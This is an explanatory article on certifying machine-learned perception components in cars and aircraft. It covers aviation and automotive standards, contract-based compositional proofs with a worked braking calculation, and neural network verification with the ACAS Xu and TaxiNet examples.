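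Line-by-line tracing is possible again once the network is finished, because the network can serve as a low-level requirement, as it did for the runway sign classifier. Each routine in the onboard code traces to a layer, and each layer's tests have exact expected outputs. DO-178C works normally here because checking that the computer multiplies by the right weights doesn't require knowing what they mean.

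The onboard code may still behave differently from the model that the developers tested. Models are usually trained on powerful machines with high-precision numbers, while a car or aircraft computer may store the weights as small integers to save time and memory. The rounding can move an estimate from just inside the margin to just outside it. Objective LM-06 therefore requires developers to document every such conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that checks on individual software or hardware items can't establish this, so developers can only make the comparison once the model runs in its real surroundings. If the manufacturer later changes the onboard processor, it must work out which objectives to revisit.

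By the end of the process, a reviewer can confirm that the data suited the requirement, that the network performed well on independent test data, and that the onboard code implements the same network. A network that relies on warning triangles can pass all three checks. The process catches this only if somebody wrote a data requirement for lorries without triangles. EASA therefore expects additional safety measures where developers can't explain the model's internal logic, and it is exploring runtime monitors among other methods.

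### How far the aviation documents have got

None of this was a finished standard in autumn 2026. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026. By April 2026, according to EUROCAE's *Broadcast #24* (2026), it had resolved all the objections to the draft and was aiming to publish in the third quarter. At the end of October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The companion report on use cases, which would show developers how to apply the standard, is planned for June 2027.

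The first issue will also be narrow. It covers only supervised learning, which trains the network on labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It leaves out information security and human factors. Developers can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for a level above DAL C, a limit the committee describes as a precaution because the technology is new. An aircraft function comparable to the car's braking would fall outside it, since a failure that can kill even a few people calls for at least DAL B.

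EASA has two documents of its own in progress. The first is a proposed set of rules, NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA, 2026) and covers Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which cooperates with them under their oversight. These levels describe how much the system does without a person and are separate from assurance levels A to E. The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

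The other document is Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, the guidance that contains the learning-assurance objectives. EASA (2026) released it on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers Level 3, where the responsible person may be remote or absent. In September EASA still described it as a proposed issue.

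Applicants don't have to wait for all this, because EASA can attach special conditions, based on the concept papers, to an individual project where the existing rules don't cover a learned component. The UK CAA has consulted on the same kind of measure because, according to its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, the specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately address machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA has said it will at first accept only constituents that are trained offline by supervised learning and contain no Level A or B items. These limits are nearly the same as those in ED-324.

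### The FAA starts from applications

EASA writes general guidance before it approves products. The FAA instead invites companies to bring real projects, preferably with low criticality, and expects general standards to come out of that experience. It uses its existing certification process wherever it can. If the existing methods don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a way to show compliance and record it in an issue paper, which applies to that case. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety limits the first approvals to models that don't keep learning in service.

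The FAA also objects to the draft standard itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that ED-324 concentrates on the development process instead of on the model that ends up in the aircraft. The FAA would like applicants to write requirements about measurable characteristics of that model and give evidence for each:

- how closely its output matches the expected output in the data
- what it does inside and outside its operational design domain
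- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The objection is reasonable. A good process for hand-written code produces requirements and code that a reviewer can compare. A team can follow a good process for a network and still end up with one that relies on warning triangles, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the paperwork.

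The FAA's list still has this problem. Most of the characteristics depend on the same data as learning assurance does, and the estimate of expected error is only as good as the sample it comes from. Covering all valid inputs is a clear goal when the inputs are a few numbers with known ranges, but nobody can write down the set of all valid road images. The FAA also defines unintended behaviour as what the model does with inputs outside its operational design domain. A lorry without a triangle is inside that domain, so the network's failure to react to it would count as error, not unintended behaviour. This matters because DO-178C's coverage analysis was meant to find unintended functions even when every test passed.

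The two positions also have more in common than they appear to. EASA's objectives include measured performance and a generalisation bound, and the committee's slides call the draft's approach performance-based. But an applicant who wants approval from both EASA and the FAA may have to prepare two sets of evidence. DO-178C avoided this duplication because both agencies accept it. In NPA 2025-07, EASA acknowledged the draft of ED-324 but worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking. If the FAA doesn't recognise the standard, the duplication will remain.

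The FAA is also paying for research at assurance levels where ED-324 doesn't apply. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report from GE Aerospace, works on a safety argument for a learned system at the highest assurance level. The report, which is research and not an approval, uses the Overarching Properties, three general claims proposed by researchers as an alternative to a long list of objectives. The developer must show that the specification captures what people want, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything extra in the implementation causes no unacceptable harm. The last property addresses unintended functions directly, but the developer still has to find evidence for it.

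### The recommended-cruise-level network

The FAA's approach has led to agreement on at least one system, a Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA chose this function as a trial because pilots decide whether to follow its advice. It is a DAL D function, so they could work out what evidence a network needs without exposing anyone to much danger.

Collins began with a white paper in three parts. The first described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The second described the training data, how Collins collected and selected it, and the training procedure, tools and settings. The third gave test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins used the white paper to agree on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The issue paper applies to several Technical Standard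 Orders, which set the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA gave the network no relief from requirements on the grounds that it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

The function Collins chose made the network much easier to assure. Collins could check the network against the algorithm it replaced. The inputs, such as weight, wind and temperature, each have a known range, so engineers can define the whole domain and cover it densely. That makes the FAA's demand for complete data realistic. Level D also leaves out the objectives for low-level requirements. If the network recommends a poor altitude, probably either the flight wastes fuel or the pilot ignores the advice.

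The distance network in the car has none of these advantages. The cruise-level case shows that the FAA will accept a neural network under its existing rules when the evidence is good, but that evidence was unusually easy to get. The account of the case comes partly from the applicant, since Cofer is one of its three authors. It also gives no accuracy figures.

### What the car standards add

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers safety of the intended functionality, which ISO 26262 leaves out. It addresses harm caused by a function that works as built but isn't good enough for a situation, or by foreseeable misuse.

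The central idea is the triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a weakness in the function into dangerous behaviour, such as low sun behind a lorry or a crest in the road. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they already know about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them, then try to shrink the dangerous groups. For a known dangerous scenario, they can improve the function or restrict where the car operates, then test that the change worked. To find unknown ones, they search, for instance with long test drives and varied simulation, until the remaining risk meets a target they set in advance.

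ISO 21448 gives carmakers a way to record a condition that nobody foresaw, such as a hill, once someone has identified it. The record links this triggering condition to a design change and the tests of that change, much as DO-178C has derived requirements passed to the safety engineers. The weak point is the unknown dangerous scenarios, because carmakers can only estimate their number from how rarely new ones turn up.

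ISO 21448 applies to any such function, learned or not. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard and with less agreement. Under it, developers refine the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the AI component, and treat the datasets as products with their own requirements, safety analysis and verification. They write an assurance argument for the component and monitor it after release, so that problems on the road lead to new data and retraining. The process resembles aviation's learning assurance but has no limit like DAL C. Developers choose their own metrics and target values and must justify them.

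### AMLAS

Neither ISO document goes into as much detail about the argument itself as AMLAS, the University of York guidance that supplied the earlier example of boxes around pedestrians. It is not a standard, and no regulator requires it, but the drafters of ED-324 drew on it. AMLAS divides the work into six stages and provides a template argument for each, into which developers put their own claims and evidence. For the distance network, the stages would look like this:

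| Stage | What the developers must argue |
|---|---|
| Scoping | The margin on the distance estimate is the right safety requirement for this component in this car |
| Requirements | The measurable requirements on the network, such as the permitted fraction of large errors, are enough to meet the margin requirement |
| Data | The images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for those requirements |
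| Learning | The choice of model and training settings was sound, and the model passes the developers' internal tests |
| Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that the developers never used |
| Deployment | The model still meets the safety requirement inside the car, including when its inputs or outputs go wrong |

Developers train on one data set and use another for internal tests as they improve the model. They have no access to the verification set, so they can't adjust the network to it, as happened with the runway sign classifier.

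The requirements stage is the most useful addition. It gives developers a place and a form for the argument that Salay and colleagues found missing, but they still have to supply the content. If they claim that a certain rate of large errors is acceptable, they need a reason that considers the rest of the car, such as how many images in a row would have to be wrong before the car braked too late. They also have to account for errors occurring together, which is likely because consecutive images of the same lorry look alike.

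### The UN regulation on automated driving

Carmakers need government approval as well as good standards. Many countries base their vehicle rules on regulations written at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its first regulation on automated driving, No. 157, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways. In January 2026, a UNECE working party completed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, and the forum that adopts such regulations planned to vote on it in June. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after countries receive notice, so if the forum approved the draft in June, it would take effect around the beginning of 2027 at the earliest.

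The draft assesses the driving system as a whole. The manufacturer must show that it has a safety management system, meaning an organised way to find and control risks throughout the vehicle's life, and present a safety case that the automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk. Authorities audit both and test the vehicle on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles in service and reports safety problems.

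None of this prescribes how to verify a neural network or sets an assurance level for one. A manufacturer can use evidence about a network that estimates distance to support a claim in its safety case, and ISO/PAS 8800 or AMLAS would help it organise that evidence. A manufacturer whose single network turns images into steering and braking can also present a safety case, but it has no separate distance estimate to give evidence about, so its claims rest much more heavily on tests of the complete car.

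## How do contracts let the proof of a system be split among its parts?

A carmaker can collect evidence about a separate distance estimate, but that evidence supports the safety case only if someone also proves that the car will stop when the estimate is good enough. Contracts let engineers build that proof from statements that each cover one component.

Checking the whole car at once, instead of splitting the proof, soon becomes impossible. Three components with a thousand possible states each can have a billion combined states, and a component that takes in images adds far more. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, put the number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels at 256 to the power 1,800,000.

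### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers write a contract as a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. In the example, the camera and the distance software together count as one component. Its assumption is that the camera has a clear view of any stationary obstacle in the lane. Its guarantee is that the reading is always within 2 m of the true distance.

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) proposed an early general model of such contracts for embedded systems, the computers built into machines like cars. The standard definition, which Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, also use, is about behaviours. A behaviour is a complete history of the quantities in the system, which here are the true distance, the reading, the car's speed and the brake request at every moment of a drive. Both A and G are sets of behaviours, namely those in which the assumption or the guarantee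 is true. A component M is also a set, containing every behaviour that the component allows. M satisfies the contract (A, G) if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

A component satisfies its contract if the guarantee is true whenever the component runs and the assumption is true. If the assumption is false, the component may do anything. In thick fog, the distance software could report 500 m for a lorry 20 m away and still satisfy its contract.

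Behaviours outside A don't matter, so adding them all to G doesn't change which components satisfy the contract. A contract with this larger G is in saturated form. This shortens the condition above to M ⊆ G, along with the formulas for refinement and composition.

### The basic rule and its proof

When engineers connect two components with behaviours M₁ and M₂, the combined system can only do what both allow, so its behaviours are M₁ ∩ M₂. The distance software rules out drives in which the distance reading is wrong by more than 2 m. The decision software rules out drives in which the reading gets too short and the car doesn't brake. The combined system therefore rules out both kinds of drive.

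The basic assume-guarantee rule has two premises and a conclusion. If M₁ satisfies a property P under an assumption A, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ with M₂ satisfies P. The proof takes one line:

M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ M₁ ∩ A ⊆ P

The first step is valid because M₂ satisfies A, which means every behaviour of M₂ is in A. The second step is the other premise, that M₁ satisfies P under A.

For the car, P is the requirement that it stops before it reaches the obstacle. A is the condition that the readings are within 2 m of the truth. M₂ is the camera with the distance software, and M₁ is the rest of the car, including its motion. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) divides a taxiing aircraft in the same way, separating the camera and its neural network from the controller and the aircraft's movement.

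The camera and distance software satisfy A only when the view is clear, so the proof has to include that condition. If V is the set of drives with a clear view, then M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ V ⊆ M₁ ∩ A ⊆ P, and the car stops on every drive in V. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, prove this version and extend it to a chain of any number of components, each relying on the one before.

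Nobody has to examine M₁ ∩ M₂ directly. An engineer can check M₁ with a calculation, without knowing how the distance software works, while another team collects evidence that the software satisfies A.

### The braking calculation

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The brakes take hold 0.2 seconds after the brake request, then slow the car by 6 m/s every second. During the delay the car covers 20 × 0.2 = 4 m. The braking distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/(2a), which is 400/12 = 33.3 m. The car therefore needs 37.3 m to stop.

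The decision software doesn't know the true distance. If the reading is 39.3 m, the lorry might be only 37.3 m away, so the software has to request full braking at 39.3 m. This gives three contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and distance software | Clear view of the obstacle | The reading is within 2 m of the true distance |
| Decision software | Speed is at most 20 m/s | Full braking request as soon as the reading falls to 39.3 m, held until the car has stopped |
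| Brakes | Speed is at most 20 m/s and the road has enough grip | Deceleration of at least 6 m/s² within 0.2 s of the request, until the car has stopped |

The guarantee for the whole car follows from these:

1. Consider the moment when the lorry is 37.3 m away. The reading is at most 39.3 m, so the decision software has requested full braking, either now or earlier.
2. In the next 0.2 s the car travels at most 4 m, which leaves 33.3 m.
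3. The brakes then stop the car within 33.3 m.

So if the view is clear, the road has enough grip and the car is going no faster than 20 m/s, it stops before it hits the lorry. In the worst case, when the reading is 2 m too long, it stops with no gap. A real design would add some clearance and round up, since the exact figures are 37⅓ m and 39⅓ m. If the reading is 2 m too short, the car starts braking at 41.3 m and stops 4 m from the lorry.

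The calculation assumes that readings arrive continuously. If the camera delivered an image only every 0.1 s, the car could travel up to 2 m between readings, and the threshold would have to rise by the same amount.

The proof requires much less than the perception contract guarantees. The reading only has to fall to 39.3 m once before the lorry is 37.3 m away, because after that the braking request stays on. It could be wrong by 30 m when the lorry is 100 m away, provided it still falls to 39.3 m in time. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues call a condition like this the weakest assumption, because every perception component that would keep the rest of the system safe satisfies it. They compute it automatically for models with a finite number of states. A carmaker would still want accurate readings at 100 m as a separate requirement, because a reading that is far too short makes the car brake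 unnecessarily.

### Replacing a component

Suppose the carmaker retrains the distance network, and the new version is accurate to 1.5 m whenever the view is clear. Nobody needs to repeat the calculation or recheck the brakes, because the three steps relied only on the reading being within 2 m of the true distance, which is still true.

The general relation is refinement. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G), both in saturated form, if

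A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

The refined contract assumes no more than the original and guarantees at least as much. A′ contains A because a weaker assumption is true in more situations. Any component M that satisfies the refined contract also satisfies the original, since M ⊆ G′ and G′ ⊆ G give M ⊆ G.

A network must meet both conditions to refine the original contract. One that is accurate to 1 m but only in daylight fails the first, because the view can also be clear under street lights at night. One that is accurate only to 3 m fails the second. If the carmaker fitted it and left the threshold at 39.3 m, the car might not start braking until the lorry was 36.3 m away, and would hit the lorry at about 3.5 m/s. The engineers could raise the threshold to 40.3 m, but the decision software would then have a new contract too, and they would have to redo the calculation.

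The team still has to repeat all the tests of the retrained network to show that it satisfies its contract, but can reuse the rest of the evidence. If the only evidence were test drives of the complete car, the new network would make all of it out of date. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for splitting a system up.

They tried this on a simulated emergency-braking system with perception, control and brakes as separate components. They proved the contract for the part of the control system that triggers emergency braking and took the accuracy of the radar and laser sensors from assumed manufacturers' specifications. That settled 35% of the situations in their model without any simulation, so they could spend all their testing on the remaining 65%. After eight hours of simulation, they could claim with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance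 in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% at the same confidence when they tested the system as a whole. I would not read much into the exact figures, because the sensor specifications are hypothetical and the study's camera is simulated by adding a small random error to the true distance, without a neural network. The comparison does show that known facts about some components reduce the amount of testing needed for the rest.

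### Combining contracts

Refinement compares two contracts for the same component. Composition takes the contracts of two connected components and gives the contract of the pair. In saturated form, the composition of (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂)

The pair guarantees everything that each component guarantees. Its assumption covers the situations in which both components' assumptions are true, plus those in which at least one component breaks its guarantee. Including the second group removes assumptions that the components satisfy for each other.

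In the car, the first component is the camera with the distance software, and the second is the rest of the car, which assumes accurate readings, enough grip and a speed of at most 20 m/s. Take any drive with a clear view, enough grip and a permitted speed. If the distance software keeps its guarantee, the readings are accurate, so both components' assumptions hold and the drive is in A₁ ∩ A₂. If the software breaks its guarantee, the drive is in the other part of A. Either way the drive is in A, so the contract for the whole car doesn't need to assume accurate readings, only conditions on the road and the speed.

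According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), the composition is the strongest contract that a system satisfies when each of its parts satisfies its own. The strongest contract isn't always the most useful, because its formulas get longer with every component and mention internal quantities, such as the reading, that don't interest people outside the system. Incer and colleagues built their tool, Pacti, to give up some of that strength and return a shorter contract that mentions only the inputs and outputs of the combined system. Given the requirement on the whole car and the contracts of every component but one, Pacti can also compute a contract for the missing one. With the brakes and the 39.3 m threshold already fixed, the carmaker could use this to find that the distance software may overstate the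 distance by at most 2 m. Another tool, OCRA, checks refinement between contracts about how a system behaves over time.

The tools don't handle all the mathematics automatically. Pacti's first version worked with linear inequalities, which are enough for the car at a fixed 20 m/s. If the speed can vary, the v² in the stopping distance makes the problem nonlinear. Vin and colleagues' braking example involved similar arithmetic, so they had to write the last refinement proof by hand, although a computer checked it.

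### When two components rely on each other

So far, the rest of the car has relied on the distance software but not the other way round. Real components often rely on each other. Hard braking tips the nose of the car down, which shifts the road in the camera image and can spoil the distance estimate. The supplier of the distance software might therefore guarantee accuracy only as long as the car hasn't braked hard. The decision software can guarantee not to brake hard while the lorry is more than 41.3 m away, but only as long as the readings are accurate.

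Even if each component guarantees what the other assumes, it does not follow in general that both guarantees are true. Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* gives a short counterexample, in which two components place no restrictions on anything and the same property is each one's assumption and guarantee. For example, any component satisfies the contract "the car stops, assuming that the car stops". Two components with this contract each guarantee what the other assumes, but the car may still not stop.

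Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, show when the circular argument works. In their example, one process repeatedly copies the variable y into x, and another copies x into y. Both variables start at 0. Each process guarantees that its variable is always 0, assuming that the other's is, and together they keep both at 0. The same processes also satisfy a different pair of contracts, in which each guarantees that its variable eventually becomes 1, assuming that the other's eventually does, but neither variable ever becomes 1.

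The difference is whether a failure happens at a particular moment. If x must always be 0 but changes, there is a first moment when it changes. The first process to change its variable would break its guarantee while the other process was still keeping its own, which the first process's contract forbids. A safety property is one that can only fail at a definite moment. "Eventually 1" isn't a safety property, because there is never a moment at which it has definitely failed.

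Accurate readings and no early braking are both safety properties, so the circular argument works for the car. If either property fails, there is a first failure. If that is a wrong reading, the car hadn't braked hard before then, so the distance software broke its contract. If it is early braking, the readings were accurate up to that point, so the decision software broke its contract. The two properties can't fail at the same instant, because the nose dips only after the brakes take hold, so a reading depends only on earlier braking.

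The argument wouldn't work if the contracts were about what eventually happens. Suppose images blur at speed, so the distance software guarantees only that it will eventually detect the lorry if the car eventually slows down. Suppose also that the decision software guarantees only that the car will eventually slow down if something detects the lorry. A car that never detects the lorry and never slows down satisfies both contracts.

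The definition of satisfying a contract, M ∩ A ⊆ G, has another problem because it applies to whole drives. Suppose the assumption is that the car never brakes hard. Any drive with an emergency stop violates that assumption and falls outside A, so the distance software satisfies its contract even if it gave a very inaccurate reading before the car braked. Abadi and Lamport had used this kind of definition in earlier work, but replaced it with a stricter one that requires the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. The readings then have to be accurate until the braking starts, which is all the calculation needs.

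This turns the circular argument into a proof by induction over time, in which each guarantee holds at one step because the other held at all earlier steps. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) mentions another solution, which is to put the components in a fixed order so that their assumptions no longer form a cycle. Pacti avoids the problem by not allowing two components to be composed if each one's assumptions depend on the other's output.

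Maier proved that if a circular rule never gives a wrong answer, and engineers can check its conditions one component at a time, then the rule can't prove that some systems meet their requirements even though they do. Namjoshi and Trefler found a circular rule that can prove every true property. As far as I can tell, the two results are compatible because Namjoshi and Trefler let engineers add helper statements about the components, while Maier asks whether a rule works with the properties exactly as given. A failed proof may therefore mean only that the contracts need an extra statement. Namjoshi and Trefler also show that engineers can translate a circular proof into a non-circular one.

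### What the method demands

Splitting the proof this way requires an interface between components that the contracts can refer to. The car's contracts refer to the reading, a number in metres that one component produces and another uses. If a single network turned images directly into braking, there would be no reading for the 2 m guarantee to apply to.

A component's guarantee also has to use quantities at its own interface. Pacti enforces this by letting assumptions mention only the component's inputs, and guarantees only its inputs and outputs. The distance network takes in an array of pixels and outputs a reading, so a contract for the network alone could not mention the true distance. The contract makes sense only because the component includes the camera, so that its input is the scene in front of the car, which does have a true distance. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues also keep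 the sensor and the network together, and they consider it infeasible to verify that combination formally.

Someone has to find suitable assumptions and guarantees, which the 2018 paper by Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu describes as typically a difficult manual process. The contracts also have to cover everything that matters. Suppose the retrained network is more accurate but needs more computing time, and it shares a chip with the decision software. The network can satisfy its contract while making the decision software too slow to satisfy its own. Contract theory can handle this if the decision software's contract includes an assumption about its share of the chip, but engineers often leave out things that have never caused trouble before.

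Finally, the surroundings have to satisfy the assumptions. When one component relies on another, engineers can check this by comparing contracts, but the road has no contract. On a wet surface where the car can only slow at 4 m/s², it needs 54 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it starts braking 37.3 m from the lorry, it hits the lorry at about 11.5 m/s, or 42 km/h, even though every component has satisfied its contract. The car also hits the lorry with every contract satisfied if the lorry is just over the crest of a hill and comes into view at 25 m. In both cases the proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply because an assumption is false.

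## Can a contract be written and verified for a perception network?

The braking proof assumes that every reading from the camera and distance software is within 2 m of the true distance. If the software is a neural network, someone has to show that it meets this contract. Engineers can now prove some contracts about neural networks with automatic solvers, but they can't state this one in a form that a solver accepts.

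### How a solver checks a network

The decision software might contain a small network that approximates the car's stopping distance from its speed. With the brakes assumed so far, the exact answer at speed v is 0.2v + v²/12 metres. For speeds up to 20 m/s, a toy network with a single neuron comes within 2.3 m of it:

N(v) = 2.71v − 16.7 + 1.67 · max(0, 10 − v)

The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. The neuron is on when its input is positive, which happens here when the speed is below 10 m/s, and off otherwise. Once the solver fixes which neurons are on, a ReLU network is a linear formula.

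Suppose the contract requires the output to be at most 38 m for any speed from 0 to 20 m/s. The solver searches for a counterexample, a permitted speed with a higher output. It starts with a quick calculation that bounds each part of the formula separately. The linear part is at most 37.5 m, at 20 m/s, and the neuron's part is at most 16.7 m, at 0 m/s. Adding them gives a limit of 54.2 m, which is too high to prove the contract because the two maximums occur at different speeds.

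The solver therefore splits the problem at 10 m/s. Above that speed, the neuron is off and the output is at most 37.5. Below it, the neuron is on, the formula simplifies to 1.04v, and the output is at most 10.4. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the contract is true for every speed in the range, including speeds nobody tested.

A network with 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off. Solvers avoid checking most of them because many neurons stay on, or stay off, for all the inputs in question. They split only on the other neurons, and drop a branch as soon as its bound is good enough to prove the property. Some problems are still too hard for them. Verifying even simple networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

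In 2018 Păsăreanu and colleagues described an early success with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the FAA was developing. It used 45 small networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and chooses "clear of conflict" or one of four turns. The researchers took about 2.7 million inputs with known advisories, grouped neighbouring inputs with the same advisory, and used the Reluplex solver to check the whole region around each group. In 125 regions they proved that the network always gives the right advisory. In 52 more they proved only that it never gives certain wrong advisories. The solver also found encounters, confirmed by the developers, where the network advised a strong right turn when no turn was necessary.

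Each proved region is a contract that assumes the five numbers lie within a stated distance of a stated point and guarantees the advisory. The 177 regions don't cover every possible encounter.

### Larger networks

Solvers have improved a great deal since then, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the problems for that year. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are among the smaller networks, and the largest is an image classifier with 138 million.

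The size of a network is a poor guide to how much a proof covers. For the large classifier, the properties concern small changes to particular photographs, ranging from one altered pixel value to all 150,528. The competition also includes vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, which their designers limited to two or three layers to make verification more feasible. These transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the property allows each pixel value to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

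In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem. They also had to tighten the rules on rounding. Many tools reason as if computers did exact arithmetic, so a counterexample close to the limit can appear or vanish depending on the software that runs the network. The organisers now require a fixed software version, which makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't settle which verdict is right. Onboard computers also round their arithmetic, so the same problem arises there.

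### Why the 2 m guarantee is different

A solver needs the assumption and the guarantee as formulas over the network's inputs and outputs. These are easy to write for stopping distance, where speed is an input, and for ACAS Xu, where the distance to the other aircraft is an input. But the distance network's inputs are pixels, and no equation turns those into the true distance, so engineers can't write "all images of a lorry 40 m away" as a formula.

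Engineers can write a weaker contract around a single photograph. Suppose a laser scanner measured 40 m to a lorry when the camera took the photograph. A solver might then prove that the network's distance estimate stays between 38 m and 42 m if every pixel value changes by at most 1/255. But the car moves 2 m in the next tenth of a second, and some pixels along the lorry's edges change from sky to tarpaulin. Those pixels change by far more than 1/255, so the proof doesn't cover the next image.

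Another approach generates the images, which makes the true distance an input again. One of the 2025 competition problems does this for a vehicle ahead of a car. A generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the scenery, and draws a camera image with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Joined together, the two form a single network with five inputs, and a solver can check that the estimate stays close to the input distance.

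The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which in this problem are at most 64 by 64 pixels. If the generator was trained on pictures of broken-down lorries with warning triangles, it may never produce a broken-down lorry without one. The proof then won't show that the perception network depends on the triangle.

### Working backwards from the controller

Engineers can also leave the network out of the proof and compute the weakest assumption, which is the least that the rest of the system needs from the network. In 2023 Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, an experimental network that helps an airplane follow the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the airplane is from the line and at what angle it is pointing, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The airplane must stay within 8 m of the line and point within 35°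 of the line's direction.

The simplest version of their model has three positions and three headings. "Centre" means within 2.7 m of the line, and "straight" means within about 11.7° of its direction. At each step the controller looks up the estimate and gives one of three commands:

| Estimated position | Pointing left | Straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
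| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right of centre | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

The model also specifies how each command moves the airplane. If a centred airplane pointing straight ahead turns right, it ends up right of centre and pointing right. If it then goes straight, it leaves the taxiway, and if it turns right again, it exceeds the 35° limit.

The method has six steps:

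1. Check the system with perfect estimates. TaxiNet's controller passes, so any remaining danger comes from perception.
2. Let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and mark every breach of a limit as an error.
3. Work backwards from the errors. If a situation can lead to an error through steps that perception can't influence, such as the airplane's own movement, mark it as an error too.
4. Merge situations that are indistinguishable from the signals the assumption may mention. If one of them is an error, treat them all as errors.
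5. Permit every sequence that the rest of the system can never produce, since it does no harm.
6. Delete the errors. The remaining sequences make up the weakest assumption.

When the airplane is right of centre and pointing right, only a left turn is safe, so the network must give one of the three estimates for which the controller turns left. It may place the airplane in the centre when it is really 7 m to the right, as long as its heading estimate is correct. If the airplane is in the centre and pointing straight, the network can output anything for one step, because no single command from there breaks a limit.

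Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that, in the model, this assumption is necessary and sufficient for safety. They also turn it into a separate rule for each true position and heading, like the one for the airplane on the right. Testers can apply these rules to single labelled images, and the team's industrial partner uses them to help write requirements for networks. A network that always obeys the rules satisfies the assumption, but evidence that it always obeys them has to come from testing.

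The calculation itself takes little compute. In the simplest version, the controller and airplane together have 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 positions instead of 3, they have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The larger calculation took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

### Monitoring the assumption

The full assumption refers to the airplane's true position, which is unavailable during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a stricter version that refers only to the estimates. Software can check the estimates against this version at run time and stop the airplane if they violate it.

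A monitor can catch wrong estimates by looking only at estimates because the model airplane starts from a known place and moves predictably. The estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine where the airplane is. The monitor is in effect doing dead reckoning, working out the position from the starting point and the movements since. The sizes of the assumptions fit this explanation, because the model airplane can reach exactly 7 combinations of position and heading in the simplest version and 301 in the finest. A real airplane skids on wet tarmac, and crosswinds push it sideways, so the calculated position drifts away from the true one and the guarantee no longer applies.

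The car can't use this trick because it first meets the lorry at an unknown distance. If the readings can be arbitrarily wrong, the lorry could be 37.3 m ahead whatever the first reading is. The only assumption about the readings alone that guarantees safety is therefore that the first one triggers the brakes.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

A monitor that always stopped the airplane would be safe but useless, so the researchers estimated how often theirs would act. They ran the network on 11,108 images from their industrial partner and counted its errors for each true position and heading. They had used the same technique in a closed-loop study of TaxiNet, where they replaced the camera and network with measured probabilities and calculated how likely the whole system was to stay safe.

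Their reported figures show that the network performs well when the airplane is in the centre of the taxiway and poorly when it is to either side. The network placed the airplane in the centre 96.2% of the time when it was there, but also 68.1% of the time when it was left of centre and 39.8% of the time when it was right of centre.

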